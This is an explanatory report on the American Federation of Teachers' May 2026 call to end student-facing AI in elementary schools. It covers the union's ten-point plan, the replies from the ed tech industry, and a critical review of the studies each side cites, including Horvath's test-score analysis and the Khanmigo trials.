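# Reactions to the American Federation of Teachers' May 2026 Call to End Student-Facing AI in Elementary Schools

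## What the union demanded on May 27, 2026

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) is the second-largest teachers' union in the United States, with about 1.8 million members, including nurses, college staff and public employees as well as schoolteachers. On May 27, 2026, its president, Randi Weingarten, called in a speech at the National Press Club in Washington for an end to student-facing artificial intelligence (AI) in elementary schools. Student-facing AI is AI that pupils use themselves, such as a chatbot that tutors them in arithmetic, as opposed to AI that a teacher uses to draft a lesson. Much of it is now generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content in response to a user's instructions.

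The demand was one part of a ten-point plan, "Devices Down, Eyes Up, Hands-On," which also covered screens, privacy, research, school funding and taxes. The demand attracted attention partly because the AFT had launched a teacher-training academy less than a year earlier with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. School districts and legislatures had already begun to restrict classroom technology before the speech, so rules that came after May 27 were not necessarily responses to it.

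### Three age limits

Weingarten (2026) set out age limits in the first two of her ten points in *Devices down, eyes up, hands-on*. She wanted no screens, expressly including online tests, from prekindergarten through second grade (roughly ages four to eight), except for a "compelling reason" such as supporting a student with special needs. She also wanted no student-facing AI in elementary schools and a total ban, until at least age 16, on "social companion" chatbots, which are built to simulate a human relationship or give continuing emotional support.

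Under the union's demands, a first grader would work without a screen. A fourth grader could use a laptop, but not an AI tutor on it. A seventh grader could use AI if an educator supervised, a condition that Weingarten applied even to lessons in digital literacy. A fifteen-year-old could use AI on the same terms but could not have a companion chatbot. Because she asked for a total ban, this would presumably apply at home as well as at school.

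Weingarten did not say which grade she counted as the last of elementary school, which in most American districts ends with fifth or sixth, and she did not define student-facing AI. *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans* (Sparks, 2026) gives digital tutors as an example. Those clearly count, but schools also use practice programs that adjust their difficulty to each pupil, and whether those count depends on the definition of AI. The special-needs exception applies only to the screen ban. Read literally, the wording would let a second grader with a disability use a screen but bar a fifth grader with the same disability from using an AI tool that reads text aloud. It seems unlikely that the union meant this, but a district copying the wording into a policy would have to decide whether the exception also covers AI tools.

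The union's documents differ even on the age limit for companion chatbots. The speech uses "until at least age 16" and the press release refers to students under 16. AFT's *10 Point Plan* (2026), a one-page version the union released in June, uses "through age 16," which adds a year.

### Why "AI ban" is the wrong name for it

"I'm not calling for an AI ban or a Chromebook bonfire," Weingarten told her audience, referring to the cheap laptops with Google software that many American schools hand out. In the union's press release, *Devices Down, Eyes Up, Hands-On*, she denies wanting "a total ban on AI or a Chromebook bonfire." Adding "total" made the denial more accurate, because she was plainly calling for some bans.

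Those bans apply to pupils, by age, and teachers could keep using AI at every grade level. The label "AI ban" is too broad because it would cover the AI tools teachers use to plan lessons as well as AI tutors for pupils.

At a union training session in San Antonio in the fall of 2025, first-grade teacher Gabriela Aguirre worked out how to make illustrated vocabulary flashcards in English and Spanish with AI. The ten points would still allow this, provided that the children got the cards on paper. But elementary pupils in Newark, New Jersey, would have to stop using Khanmigo, an AI chatbot made for schools. One day before the speech, the Newark district publicized a visit Weingarten had made to these pupils, including their praise for the chatbot, according to Chalkbeat's *Randi Weingarten backs crackdown on classroom technology, AI restrictions*.

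The label is too narrow in another way, because the rule for the youngest children is not specific to AI. It would remove typing games and digital reading tests as well as chatbots.

### The rest of the plan

Several of the other points are old union causes. Weingarten asked for adequate state and federal funding, a solid grounding in reading, mathematics and civics, and schools that look after pupils' basic needs. She wanted "active learning" (projects, practical experience and career preparation) to become normal in every grade, and she wanted the systems that judge schools to support it by counting portfolios and performances alongside or instead of standardized tests. She also asked for protection of teachers' intellectual property and academic freedom, and for teachers to make the classroom decisions about technology. That last request conflicts somewhat with the age limits, since an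 elementary teacher who thought an AI tutor was helping a pupil would not be free to keep using it.

Three points bear directly on the technology industry.

The first is a "gold standard" of safety and privacy for AI in schools. Weingarten described it as a binding agreement between schools and any company that provides AI services to educators or students, and said schools should shut out companies that refuse it. She said Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed "in principle," but the agreement was not final. Sparks learned that the companies were slow to sign up fully because they would have to change their products.

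Weingarten also proposed an independent research consortium to study what works in education, including the effects of AI and screens, without money from the industries whose products it examines. She suggested either creating a new body with public and philanthropic money or reviving the research arm of the federal Education Department. She accused the Trump administration of gutting that arm and refusing to distribute $289 million that Congress had set aside for education research. Jones and Beam (2026), in *In Pivot, Teachers Union Pitches 'Devices Down, Eyes Up, Hands-On' Plan*, pointed out the difficulty of funding the consortium without federal or technology industry money.

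Finally, the union demanded a "tech tax" to make large technology companies pay for the disruption that AI causes, such as lost jobs. Weingarten left the design open, mentioning earnings, some business operations, hardware and data processing as possible targets. The companies' agreement in principle did not cover the tax. AFT spokesperson Andrew Crook told Chalkbeat that the union had not asked them about it.

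None of the ten points is specifically about parents. Weingarten said in the speech that parents must have "a real say," but Jones and Beam, who study technology policy at Georgetown University and are mothers of young children, pointed out that the plan contains no role for parental consent.

### The reasoning

Weingarten began with phones and laptops before turning to AI. She said young people were "drowning in tech." When she started teaching in the 1990s, school computers had no internet connection; now many school systems give every pupil a device, including five-year-olds. She cited Jared Cooney Horvath, a neuroscientist who links falling test scores to the spread of education technology, or ed tech (the software and devices sold to schools), while granting that correlation is not causation. She also cited a survey of 3,000 teachers in which 88 percent said their students' attention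 spans were getting shorter. She was fairly hopeful about this finding. Following the cognitive scientist Dan Willingham, she suggested that pupils can still pay attention but are less willing to because schoolwork is dull compared with what they get online, and that schools can do something about this.

Weingarten's main worry about AI itself was cognitive offloading, which means leaving mental work to a tool instead of doing it oneself. A child who asks a chatbot to solve a word problem gets the answer but misses the struggle that was the point of the problem. Weingarten argued that this struggle matters more once machines can do the work, because people need to check what a machine tells them, challenge it and combine it with other things, and they can do that only if they already know something. She said elementary pupils also need to develop persistence and the ability to form relationships,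 which she thought children build with other people. Her "antidote" was active learning. Pupils who have to plan a school event together on a budget can't easily hand the job to a tool.

The union's strictest demand, an end to student-facing AI in elementary schools, has the least evidence behind it. Nearly all the research in Weingarten's speech concerns phones, laptops and reading on screens. She made a plausible argument about cognitive offloading but cited no study of elementary pupils using AI. The decline in test scores doesn't support the demand either, because Jones and Beam date it to 2013, years before generative AI reached classrooms. The case for keeping AI away from young children is therefore mostly precautionary. Weingarten came close to saying so herself when she called school technology "a huge experiment on kids" and said that experiments can go wrong.

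### Who could act on it

Weingarten had no power to impose any of this. A teachers' union can bargain over its members' contracts, lobby lawmakers and try to persuade the public. Districts choose classroom devices and programs within state rules, so the screen and AI limits for young children were mainly up to districts and states, and much the same is true of online tests.

Companion chatbots are harder to restrict. Jones and Beam observe that children often use them outside school hours, when school rules don't apply. A ban up to age 16 would require either legislation or companies willing to check ages and turn children away. The tech tax would require legislation. Companies can accept the privacy standard by contract without a new law, and it was the only demand the union was already negotiating with the firms concerned. In September, the AFT (2026) announced a first result, a "National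 AI Safety & Privacy Standard" agreed with Microsoft.

Bargaining was the union's most immediate way to pursue its demands. Weingarten told reporters that AI would come up in "virtually every contract negotiation" that year, and the AFT's affiliate in St. Paul, Minnesota, had already put language about AI into its new contract. A few weeks later, in the AFT column *Devices-down, eyes-up, hands-on learning* (2026), she wrote that local union leaders planned to use the ten points in negotiations and that some school districts, which she did not name, had cited them as a reason for change.

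The plan was at first the president's proposal, and it became union policy only in July, when delegates to the AFT's convention in Washington voted to campaign for its steps. *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities* (Sparks, 2026) lists a ban on screens and online tests through second grade, limits on student use of AI, protections in labor contracts and a tax on AI developers. The AI resolution is titled "Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence: Protecting Democracy, Workers, Students and the Planet" (AFT, *Resolutions adopted at Convention 2026*, 2026).

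### How the union got there

The AFT had earlier held that teachers should decide how AI was used in the classroom. In 2024 it published guardrails for classroom AI, which a committee of its members wrote around six values, starting with safety and privacy. Weingarten said in the AFT release that AI, "with all its problems and possibilities, is here to stay." The union gave more than $200,000 in grants to projects in 11 districts. Some of that money went to AI for students, including a program that the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), the AFT's largest affiliate, planned to use in New York City to help students retain what they had learned.

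AFT's position changed after the second edition of its *Commonsense Guardrails for Using Advanced Technology in Schools* (2025), which did not propose barring AI below a certain age. Under that edition, educators would decide "when, whether and how" to use technology, and teachers would tell students for each assignment whether they could use AI fully, partly or not at all. *Commonsense Guardrails* recommended AI for accessibility, such as translating text or turning it into speech. It also raised concerns about screen time and machines displacing human contact, and suggested that schools try a day each week without technology.

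In July 2025, the AFT and the UFT announced the National Academy for AI Instruction, a $23 million project to train 400,000 educators, about a tenth of the country's teachers, over five years, starting from a center in Manhattan. *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* (Gecker, 2025) reported that the three companies had promised the full $23 million: $12.5 million over five years from Microsoft, $8 million in cash and $2 million in technical resources from OpenAI, and $500,000 from Anthropic. "We went to them — they didn't come to us," Weingarten told Gecker, explaining that nobody else had offered to help.

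Under the terms, educators would design and lead the courses, the sessions would use tools from several companies, and the union would own the materials. Gecker described the arrangement as a chance for the companies to make inroads into schools. Robin Lake, director of the Center on Reinventing Public Education, a research group, warned that these were private initiatives run by companies with a stake in the outcome. OpenAI's *Working with 400,000 teachers to shape the future of AI in schools* (2025) promised educators priority access to the company's technology and credits for building their own classroom tools on it.

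Given that history, observers described a turnaround. Jones and Beam used the word "pivot" in their headline. Sparks contrasted the "seat at the table" that the union had wanted in 2025 with its new effort to keep much student use of AI out of classrooms. Chalkbeat, more mildly, described Weingarten as trying to balance encouraging teachers to use AI with lamenting what it might do to their students.

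The change was less sudden than it looked. In *AFT's Randi Weingarten on Kids' Screen Time, AI, and Engaging Conservatives* (Sparks, 2025), an interview from a few weeks after the academy's launch, Weingarten was already asking for agreements with AI companies on privacy, safety and ethics, and saying that schools would have to revisit their reliance on screens. But she still distinguished between children's phones, which she considered addictive, and computers, which worried her less. By April 19, 2026, she made less of this distinction. In an AFT column called "The technology trap," she used the "devices down, eyes up, hands on" slogan, the argument from Horvath's research and an early version of the bonfire remark. The column didn't include any age limits; she added those in her speech five weeks later.

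Weingarten explains her change of mind in the June column. She says that a conversation with Jonathan Haidt, who wrote *The Anxious Generation*, turned her unease about children and technology into alarm, and that she then did some reading and talked to parents and educators.

Weingarten sees no contradiction between the union's demands and the academy. She said in the speech that the academy exists "to help teachers master AI so that AI doesn't master them." At a June panel, reported in AFT's *In the AI revolution, who gets to lead the nation's classrooms?* (2026), she said it was meant to be neither a "cheerleader" for AI nor a "detractor." John Holleran, one of its instructors, said at the panel that the companies have no part in writing the courses, though their representatives sometimes drop in to hear what teachers think. According to Weingarten, the class most in demand is about cognitive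 offloading and critical thinking.

Training teachers to use AI is consistent with keeping it away from seven-year-olds, and teachers who understand the tools are better placed to supervise older pupils who use them. Accepting industry money for that training is harder to reconcile with Weingarten's call for AI research free of industry funding. She wants research to be independent because funders have an interest in the result, and the same worry applies, perhaps less strongly, to training. The union says its control over the content is enough protection. Weingarten told Sparks that the companies had so far "kept their promises" not to influence the curriculum.

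### Already in motion

Weingarten did not present her limits as a new idea. Parts of the program were "already starting to take hold," she said, and she mentioned Sweden's return to printed textbooks and Italy's to handwriting. In the United States, all of the following came before the speech:

- **2025:** New York banned smartphones for the whole school day, with support from the AFT's state affiliate. By May 2026 at least 38 states had restricted or banned phones in school by *Education Week*'s count; Weingarten counted 31 with bans in force.
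- **By March 2026:** Utah's legislature had passed S.B. 267, which Jones and Beam describe as a prohibition on screen time from kindergarten through third grade, with limited exceptions.
- **March 2026:** New York City's school system issued draft guidance on AI.
- **April 2026:** The Los Angeles school board voted to end screen use in kindergarten and first grade and to cap it for older pupils.
- **April 2026:** Campaigners called for a five-year pause on AI in schools.
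- **By late May 2026:** The acting US surgeon general had warned that too much screen time for children was a public health concern.

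## The education-technology industry's reply

On the day Weingarten spoke, the ed tech industry's trade association, the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA), published a reply titled "Treating Every Screen the Same is the Wrong Approach." SIIA represents nearly 400 technology, data and media companies and associations.

The industry held the position behind that title before the speech. By mid-March it was lobbying against many state bills to limit classroom technology, as PYMNTS reported in *Ed Tech Industry Scrambles to Fend Off Wave of Legislation* (2026). In April, SIIA (2026) presented its case to the Vermont Senate's education committee, which was considering a bill to regulate ed tech products.

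In that testimony, SIIA called the concern behind the bill legitimate and said parents and educators were right to ask hard questions. But it rejected any blanket limit on devices, and any law that put a reading program under the same rules as a consumer app. It argued that school software already has to comply with federal laws on privacy, filtering, accessibility and evidence. It also cited research, including a RAND finding that combining software with ordinary teaching can double a year's typical learning gains. SIIA wanted Vermont to study the question first and have the state education agency write model policies in consultation with educators, researchers, disability advocates and ed tech companies.

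Giving the companies a part in writing the policies is hard to reconcile with Weingarten's view of them. She said in May that the industry's "overwhelming influence" kept legislatures from protecting children, Sparks reported.

SIIA's title also fits only the part of the AFT plan that covers children through second grade.

Many of the other ed tech organizations' statements on the subject came before the speech or after September 2, when New York City and Los Angeles restricted pupils' use of AI. The organizations also have different interests. Amira Learning and HMH sell products to schools. Khan Academy is a nonprofit that also sells services to districts. CoSN is a professional association for school technology officials, and ISTE+ASCD is a nonprofit that serves educators. Neither represents vendors as SIIA does, though both joined it in lobbying Congress on April 30. Digital Promise is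 a nonprofit that works on technology and equity.

### What pupils do on the screen

Richard Culatta, the head of ISTE+ASCD, gave the industry's favorite argument its slogan that day, "screen value." Policy should aim for that rather than set arbitrary limits on screen time, he said in CoSN's *More Than 50 Experts From 22 States Engage Nearly 60 Congressional Offices* (2026). Kirsten Baesler, the assistant US education secretary responsible for schools, later gave districts similar advice.

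Lisa Nielsen, a longtime public-school educator and administrator, gave the fullest reply to the ten points in *Devices Down Is the Wrong Goal*, published in the trade magazine Tech & Learning. She agreed with Weingarten about active learning, privacy and independent research, and saw a real argument for the tech tax, but she thought the union had blamed devices for dull teaching. She argued that a drill sheet is just as passive on paper, and that a young child who uses a tablet to practice phonics or illustrate a story is doing something quite different from one who watches videos. She wanted schools to allow screens for young children when an adult guides the work and it doesn't crowd out play, a standard she called "more demanding than a ban."

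The distinction between active and passive use is harder to apply than a flat age limit, which a school could adopt immediately, because somebody has to judge each product and each use of it. Nielsen herself wrote that teachers can't vet every app alone and that the public reviews they would need are "fragmented, unstable, and unevenly known." The distinction also doesn't address Weingarten's worry about AI, because a child who types questions to a chatbot is active but may still be leaving the thinking to it.

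### Newark and Khanmigo

Weingarten had just seen the kind of use that the industry defends. Khan Academy, known for its online lessons, built the chatbot Khanmigo to coach pupils without giving them the answer, and the AFT had promoted it. On her May 26 visit to Newark, Weingarten watched pupils use Khanmigo at Park Elementary School. Vicki Zubovic, a Khan Academy executive, joined her. In a Newark Public Schools press release, Weingarten called the visit "very instructive."

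In June, Randi Weingarten said more about what she had learned from her visit to Newark Public Schools. "The classroom is very quiet, and it's basically a super duper tutoring center," she said, as quoted in Chalkbeat's *Randi Weingarten said Newark Public Schools visit confirmed her fears about AI* (2026). Pupils had told her that Khanmigo reinforced skills they already had and taught them nothing new. By her account, they became animated only when a teacher took a few of them aside for a science experiment. She also said she had warned the superintendent, Roger León, about what she would say in Washington, so the district presumably knew this when it publicized her visit.

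The contrast was easy to exploit. *What We're Reading* (2026), the newsletter of the education consultancy Whiteboard Advisors, led that day with Weingarten's 2025 remark to *TIME* about transformational technology, "shame on you if you hide from it," and followed it with the speech and the Newark visit.

But Newark is a less direct test of her demand than it appears. Park Elementary runs from prekindergarten through eighth grade, and the pupils in the press release talked about scientific notation and the Pythagorean theorem, which American schools usually teach around eighth grade. Pupils that old could keep using Khanmigo under the AFT's plan if a teacher supervised. The ban would affect younger children in Newark, which extended the chatbot to grades three through eight in 2024 after receiving a $25,000 grant from the Gates Foundation. The foundation has since promoted the chatbot's use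 at another Newark elementary school in *From Disruption to Discovery*.

Khan Academy has been unusually frank about the results of its chatbot, Khanmigo. Its founder, Sal Khan, predicted in 2023 that AI tutors would transform education. In April 2026 he told Chalkbeat that for many students Khanmigo had been "a non-event," in an interview republished as WSB-TV's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. He compared it to a tutor who sits at the back of a classroom waiting for pupils to ask for help, which most never do. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports that about 15 percent of students with access to Khanmigo engage with it.

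*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), a randomized trial, found the same problem. It followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Some used Khan Academy with Khanmigo during their daily remedial mathematics sessions, while the comparison group had other software and small-group teaching. The Khan Academy group gained an extra 1.3 national percentile ranks per term, about what Khan Academy's exercises achieve without AI. The typical student messaged the chatbot on only a third of practice days, often with just an answer or a click on a suggested prompt. When Chalkbeat asked Khan about the trial in August, he said the lesson was "how much motivation matters."

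Khan Academy's more favorable numbers come from Newark. In a study of about 8,000 pupils there, those who learned 60 additional skills on the platform gained 6 points on the state mathematics test, compared with a state average of 2, according to Khan Academy. But pupils who learn that many skills are probably more diligent, and the study measured practice on the whole platform from a baseline that predates Khanmigo, so it can't show what the chatbot added.

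Khan Academy doesn't seem to have answered the speech directly. The nearest thing to a reply is Khan's post *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, which he wrote after the April interview and which mentions neither Weingarten nor the AFT. He denied having said that AI tutoring failed. He wrote that only the first version had disappointed, and that the new Khanmigo prompts pupils to explain their reasoning instead of waiting for questions, which he called "cognitive onloading." The redesign addresses the weakness that the trial exposed, but the trial covered the older version, and neither provides much evidence about seven-year-olds.

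### Early reading

SIIA's list of what Vermont would lose under device restrictions began with a reading test that identifies a struggling second grader in time to help. The best-known product of this kind is Amira Learning's AI program, which listens to children read aloud. Education Week (2026) reported that the program tutors pupils, tests their reading and screens them for dyslexia, and that New Mexico requires schools to use it. In Albuquerque, 34 percent of first graders and 39 percent of second graders were proficient readers in May 2026, the district's best results since at least 2021. The district credits Amira, but there was no comparison group to show how much of the improvement was due to the software.

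Amira is the hardest case for the union's age limits. A first grader who takes its reading test is using a screen, taking an online assessment and talking to student-facing AI, all of which the AFT wants to end. The exception for pupils with special needs doesn't obviously help, because screening is meant to find out which pupils have them. A teacher can check early reading with a printed page, but only one child at a time.

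Critics have concentrated on privacy. In Action Network's *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, New York campaigners objected that Amira collects children's voices and that schools use it without asking parents. The case for these products is also weaker for tutoring than for testing. Stanford SCALE's *Study* found that elementary pupils barely used a well-known but unnamed AI reading tutor, even with time set aside for it.

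New York's September rules affected both Amira and HMH. Neither company seems to have issued a public reply.

### Disability and language

SIIA told the Vermont senators that pupils with disabilities depend on software as a legally required accommodation. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's schools who now works at the Aspen Institute, made a similar point about special education and English learners after the September bans. "We shouldn't throw that out," she said in Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) reports that some of the programs that translate or read text aloud now run on generative AI, so a ban on generative AI can also remove those programs.

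The objection is strong against the AFT's literal wording, because the union's special-needs exception covers screens but not AI. It is weaker against the rules districts have adopted. K-12 Dive reported that New York exempted pupils with disabilities who use assistive technology, as well as multilingual learners.

Nielsen's objection applies even if the exception is well drafted. She wrote that some children without a formal diagnosis benefit from enlarged text or dictation, and that a rule allowing devices only for special needs singles out the pupils who use them. The union hasn't answered this. A school could reduce the problem by letting teachers grant exceptions without paperwork, but a ban with generous exceptions starts to resemble the case-by-case judgment that Nielsen wants.

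### Rich and poor pupils

The equity argument became the main objection in September. *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (Klein, 2026) quotes Jean-Claude Brizard, the chief executive of Digital Promise and a former New York teacher and principal, calling the city's policy a "knee-jerk reaction." He said that better-off children would learn to use AI anyway and that poor children would suffer. Khan had written that banning AI in schools would be "a velvet rope disguised as caution tape," because families with money can always find tutoring.

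The objection also came from outside ed tech. Richard Buery, who runs the New York anti-poverty charity Robin Hood, said that some of the city's schools were getting promising results from limited, closely supervised use of AI tools. He overstated the ban by describing it as having no exceptions (Buery, 2026, *Statement from Richard R. Buery, Jr. CEO of Robin Hood*).

Opponents of classroom technology argue the opposite. In April, a parent told Rhode Island legislators that screens harm vulnerable children most because those children most need a teacher. To address inequality, the AFT wants school funding targeted to "level the playing field."

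Both sides assume an answer to whether the tools work for these pupils. Taking an AI tutor out of public schools hurts children who can't get one at home if it helps them, but they lose nothing if it mostly does their thinking for them. The evidence on Khan Academy's platform is mixed, and none of the benefit found came from AI. A 2025 study that predates Khanmigo found little or no benefit for lower-performing students, whereas the Tennessee pupils who gained from the platform were low performers.

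### AI literacy

Nielsen accepted that young children shouldn't use AI freely, but she thought they should learn what it is and how to question it. "Avoidance is not preparation," she wrote. ASCD's *From Panic to Proof* makes an argument about jobs, citing LinkedIn's count of 1.3 million AI-related positions that employers created in two years.

That is a better reason to teach AI to a sixteen-year-old than to a second grader, who won't finish high school until 2037 and will be using very different tools by then. Weingarten answers that children first need enough knowledge to catch a machine's mistakes. The AFT's New York affiliate, NYSUT, wants any use of AI in school to be supervised and to promote digital literacy, and its president rejected the charge of being "anti-technology." Teachers can also explain to eight-year-olds how chatbots make mistakes without giving each child a chatbot.

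One vendor shares some of the union's impatience. Two months before the speech, Amira Learning (2026) called AI literacy "a luxury" for children who can't yet read. Amira was promoting its own AI reading program, but it correctly distinguished two arguments that the industry usually makes together, since schools can use AI to teach reading without teaching children about AI.

Instead of New York's ban, Brizard proposed training adults to guide pupils, which is close to what the AFT says its academy is for. He also doubted that a ban could work, comparing AI in software to added sugar in food. Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group, called that kind of reasoning "a lazy argument." Erin Mote, who runs the education nonprofit InnovateEDU, was more hopeful than Brizard. She also dislikes limits measured in minutes, but she told K-12 Dive that New York could use the pause, and the five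 AI programs it is piloting in high schools, to find out which tools improve results.

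## The studies each side cites

Erin Mote suggested that New York use its pause to find out which tools work, which implies that nobody knows yet. For young children, that is nearly true. The union, the industry and New York's mayor all cite research or the lack of it, but most of the studies behind their arguments tested older software or screens in general, and most of the AI trials involved teenagers or adults.

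The studies usually report results in standard deviations, a measure of how far scores typically lie from the average. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would lift an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

### Horvath's falling scores

Weingarten relied most on the neuroscientist Jared Cooney Horvath, who also runs an education consulting company. His testimony to a US Senate committee in early 2026 has drawn well over two million views on C-SPAN's YouTube channel, according to Chalkbeat's *A viral case against screens in schools is winning converts* (2026). In *Written Testimony*, Horvath blamed classroom computers and software for stalled learning but didn't mention generative AI.

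The analysis that Weingarten described in her speech, Horvath's *When Correlation Repeats Across 50 States*, uses scores from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that fourth and eighth graders take in reading and mathematics. For each state, Horvath chose a year as the point when digital technology became central to its schools. He then lined the states up on that year and compared scores before and after. Scores had been rising before that point and fell after it. The decline among fourth graders was 1.45 points a year in mathematics and 1.07 in reading, and among eighth graders it was 1.81 and 1.16.

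Comparing states that went digital at different times gives better evidence than a national graph. If one state's scores began falling when it went digital in 2010, and another's when it did so in 2018, something connected with the switch is probably responsible, because a national trend would have hit both at once. Horvath compares this to seat-belt laws, which states passed at different times, with deaths falling each time. But the method works only if the dates are well spread out and nothing else changed in the same states at the same time.

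The weak point in Horvath's analysis is its dates for when each state's classrooms went digital. No central record of these dates exists, so he mostly used the year a state moved its annual tests onto computers, which for Utah was 2014. He told Fortune (2026) that from then on every Utah school needed digital infrastructure to give the test. A reader who commented on his analysis objected that such dates mark the arrival of online testing, not online teaching. Many states were also adopting the Common Core, a new set of curriculum standards, in those years.

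Scores began to fall across the country in about 2013, so any state assigned an adoption date of 2014 or 2015 would show a decline after that date whatever the cause. Horvath reports that shifting his dates by a year or two made little difference, and he takes this as a sign that the result is robust. It may be, but one would also expect this if the decline had little to do with when states adopted the technology.

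His evidence from international tests is even weaker. On PISA, which 15-year-olds take, pupils who report more computer use at school score lower. The computers may hold them back, or schools may put weaker pupils on software to help them catch up, as the Tennessee schools in the Khanmigo trial did in their remedial sessions.

Weingarten said that the Education Scorecard, a large study of test results by researchers at Harvard, Stanford and elsewhere, "identifies the same correlation." The timing matches, but Tom Kane, one of the study's leaders, gave a different explanation in an announcement by the Harvard Graduate School of Education, saying that policymakers had switched off test-based accountability and social media had taken over children's lives. The Washington Examiner's *Most students lag half a grade behind in reading scores* makes clear that these are possible drivers, not established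 causes. Kane's point about social media supports Weingarten's worries about phones, but his point about accountability is awkward for her because the ten-point plan would give standardized tests less weight.

Young children's scores haven't fallen continuously, either. Mahnken (2026) reported in *Long-Term NAEP Shows Growth for 9-Year-Olds, More Disappointment for Teens* that the average 9-year-old had gained 4 points since 2022 on a separate, long-running version of the federal test, largely because struggling pupils improved. Much of the gain is presumably recovery from the pandemic, but it happened while devices were still common in schools.

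### How a positive effect became a negative one

Horvath's testimony also summarized 398 ed-tech meta-analyses, which pooled the results of 21,155 earlier studies. The average benefit was 0.29 standard deviations. Horvath subtracted 0.42, his figure for the average effect of ordinary classroom teaching, and arrived at −0.13. For the primary-school years, where he had 781 studies, the same subtraction turned +0.39 into −0.03. His negative conclusion depends on this adjustment, which he explained in a note under his table.

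Elizabeth Tipton, a Northwestern University statistician who considers herself skeptical of ed tech, told Chalkbeat that this benchmark was wildly unrealistic. In a well-designed study, the comparison group is also taught, so the result already shows how much better or worse pupils did with the software than without it, and anything above zero is encouraging. Subtracting another 0.42 in effect counts the ordinary teaching twice.

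It doesn't follow that technology raises young children's scores by 0.39. Tipton also distrusts the underlying numbers, because they mix good studies with bad ones and cover products that no longer exist. She knew of no high-quality summary of research on ed tech as a whole. Horvath replies that companies should have to prove their products help, and that he shouldn't have to prove harm. That is a reasonable rule for buying software, but it is separate from the claim that software caused the decline.

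In Horvath's table, intelligent tutoring systems, which adapt problems and hints to each pupil, show a benefit of 0.52 before the subtraction and 0.10 after it. Horvath accepts that such programs can help with narrow, repetitive skills. This is inconvenient for the AFT because they are the closest earlier equivalent of the AI tutors it wants out of elementary schools. However, they are much more tightly scripted than a chatbot, so their results are only limited evidence of what a chatbot would do.

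His evidence for paper is stronger. His testimony cites ten meta-analyses in which people understood less when they read on screens, by 0.16 standard deviations, and four in which people learned less from typed notes than from handwritten ones, by 0.21. Weingarten used both findings. Although researchers still debate them, these findings give a school some reason to hand a fourth grader a printed book. They aren't evidence about whether an AI program can help the same child with fractions.

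Distraction is a plausible harm too. Dan Willingham, the cognitive scientist whom Weingarten cited on attention, told Chalkbeat that children with a Chromebook will find something more fun to do on it if they can. Horvath put the time off task at up to 38 minutes an hour, but his figure comes from a study of unregulated laptop use in large lecture classes, a setting unlike an elementary classroom.

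### RAND and the doubled gains

SIIA's strongest figure, the doubled learning gains it cited to Vermont's senators, has a similar history. SIIA credited the finding to RAND, a nonprofit research organization, and the claim goes back to a trial of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, a Carnegie Learning course. The federal government funded the trial with a grant of about $6 million that ran from 2007 to 2013, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale*.

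RAND's team matched 147 schools in seven states into similar pairs, then randomly chose one school in each pair to use the course while the other taught algebra as usual. More than 18,000 students took part. Those on the course were supposed to spend two days a week on the software and three with a teacher and a textbook. The software used a detailed model of how people learn algebra to track each student's reasoning. It predated ChatGPT by years and was not generative AI.

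Half of the experiment took place in high schools and half in middle schools, with none in elementary schools. In the middle schools, 99 percent of the participants were eighth graders, according to *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2026), a review by the What Works Clearinghouse, the federal service that grades education research.

In the first year, the course made no significant difference in high schools or middle schools. In the second year, high school students who used it scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher than those who didn't. The gain in middle schools was not statistically significant.

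In *The Headlines Versus The Study in Blended Algebra Program*, Reich (2013) worked out where the doubling came from. A typical student's score rose by about 0.21 standard deviations between the start-of-year and end-of-year tests. High school students who took the course in the second year gained about 0.21 more, or roughly twice as much in total. The publisher, not RAND, called this doubling, and Education Week (2013) attributed the comparison to Steve Ritter, Carnegie Learning's chief scientist.

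The arithmetic is right for one group of students in one year. In the first year, the estimate for high schools was slightly negative, about −0.1, though too uncertain to distinguish from zero. "Double" also depends on how little the average teenager gains on this test in a year, so the multiple can't be applied to seven-year-olds, who learn different things at a different pace.

Despite random assignment, students taking the course also started behind the control group, by 0.12 standard deviations in high schools and 0.33 in middle schools. Federal reviewers have disagreed about whether the middle-school half of the trial meets their standards. What Works Clearinghouse's *Cognitive Tutor* (2016), which reviewed several studies, found mixed effects on algebra and no discernible effect on mathematics in general. SIIA could fairly cite the trial as evidence that a well-made program can help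 teenagers with algebra, but the trial was a poor choice for a debate about young children.

### Trials of AI tutors

When New York and Los Angeles announced their restrictions in September, Axios described the research on AI as mixed. It reported that some studies had found that AI tutors improve learning, while other research had linked AI-assisted essay writing to weaker critical thinking, but it didn't name any of the studies. Their names matter most for the essay finding, because a study of university students who have a chatbot write their essays would tell us little about children still learning to write a paragraph.

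Stanford's AI Hub for Education has reviewed this literature twice. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found only 20 studies with strong evidence of cause and effect among more than 800 papers. None of those 20 studies tested pupils in American schools, and much of the research involved adults or sessions as short as 20 minutes. Pupils generally did better while they had the AI, but results were mixed once they had to work without it. The reviewers also concluded that AI can make a task easier while reducing deeper thinking, which is similar to Weingarten's argument about cognitive offloading.

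AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) drew on 52 papers available by November. Five of the new studies on AI for students took place in American schools, but the review still warned against applying the findings broadly.

The Khanmigo trial in Tennessee came out in August, too late to be included in that review. Oreopoulos and Low estimated that Khan Academy with its chatbot raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move an average pupil up about three percentile places. They estimated a gain of 0.14 for pupils who participated actively all year. But pupils used the chatbot in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

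Results from other countries look better. The survey *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial with 759 secondary school students in Nigeria, some of whom practiced English with an AI chatbot. When later tested without the chatbot, those students scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the others on an English test and 0.21 higher on their regular school exam, so gains from AI can last after it is taken away.

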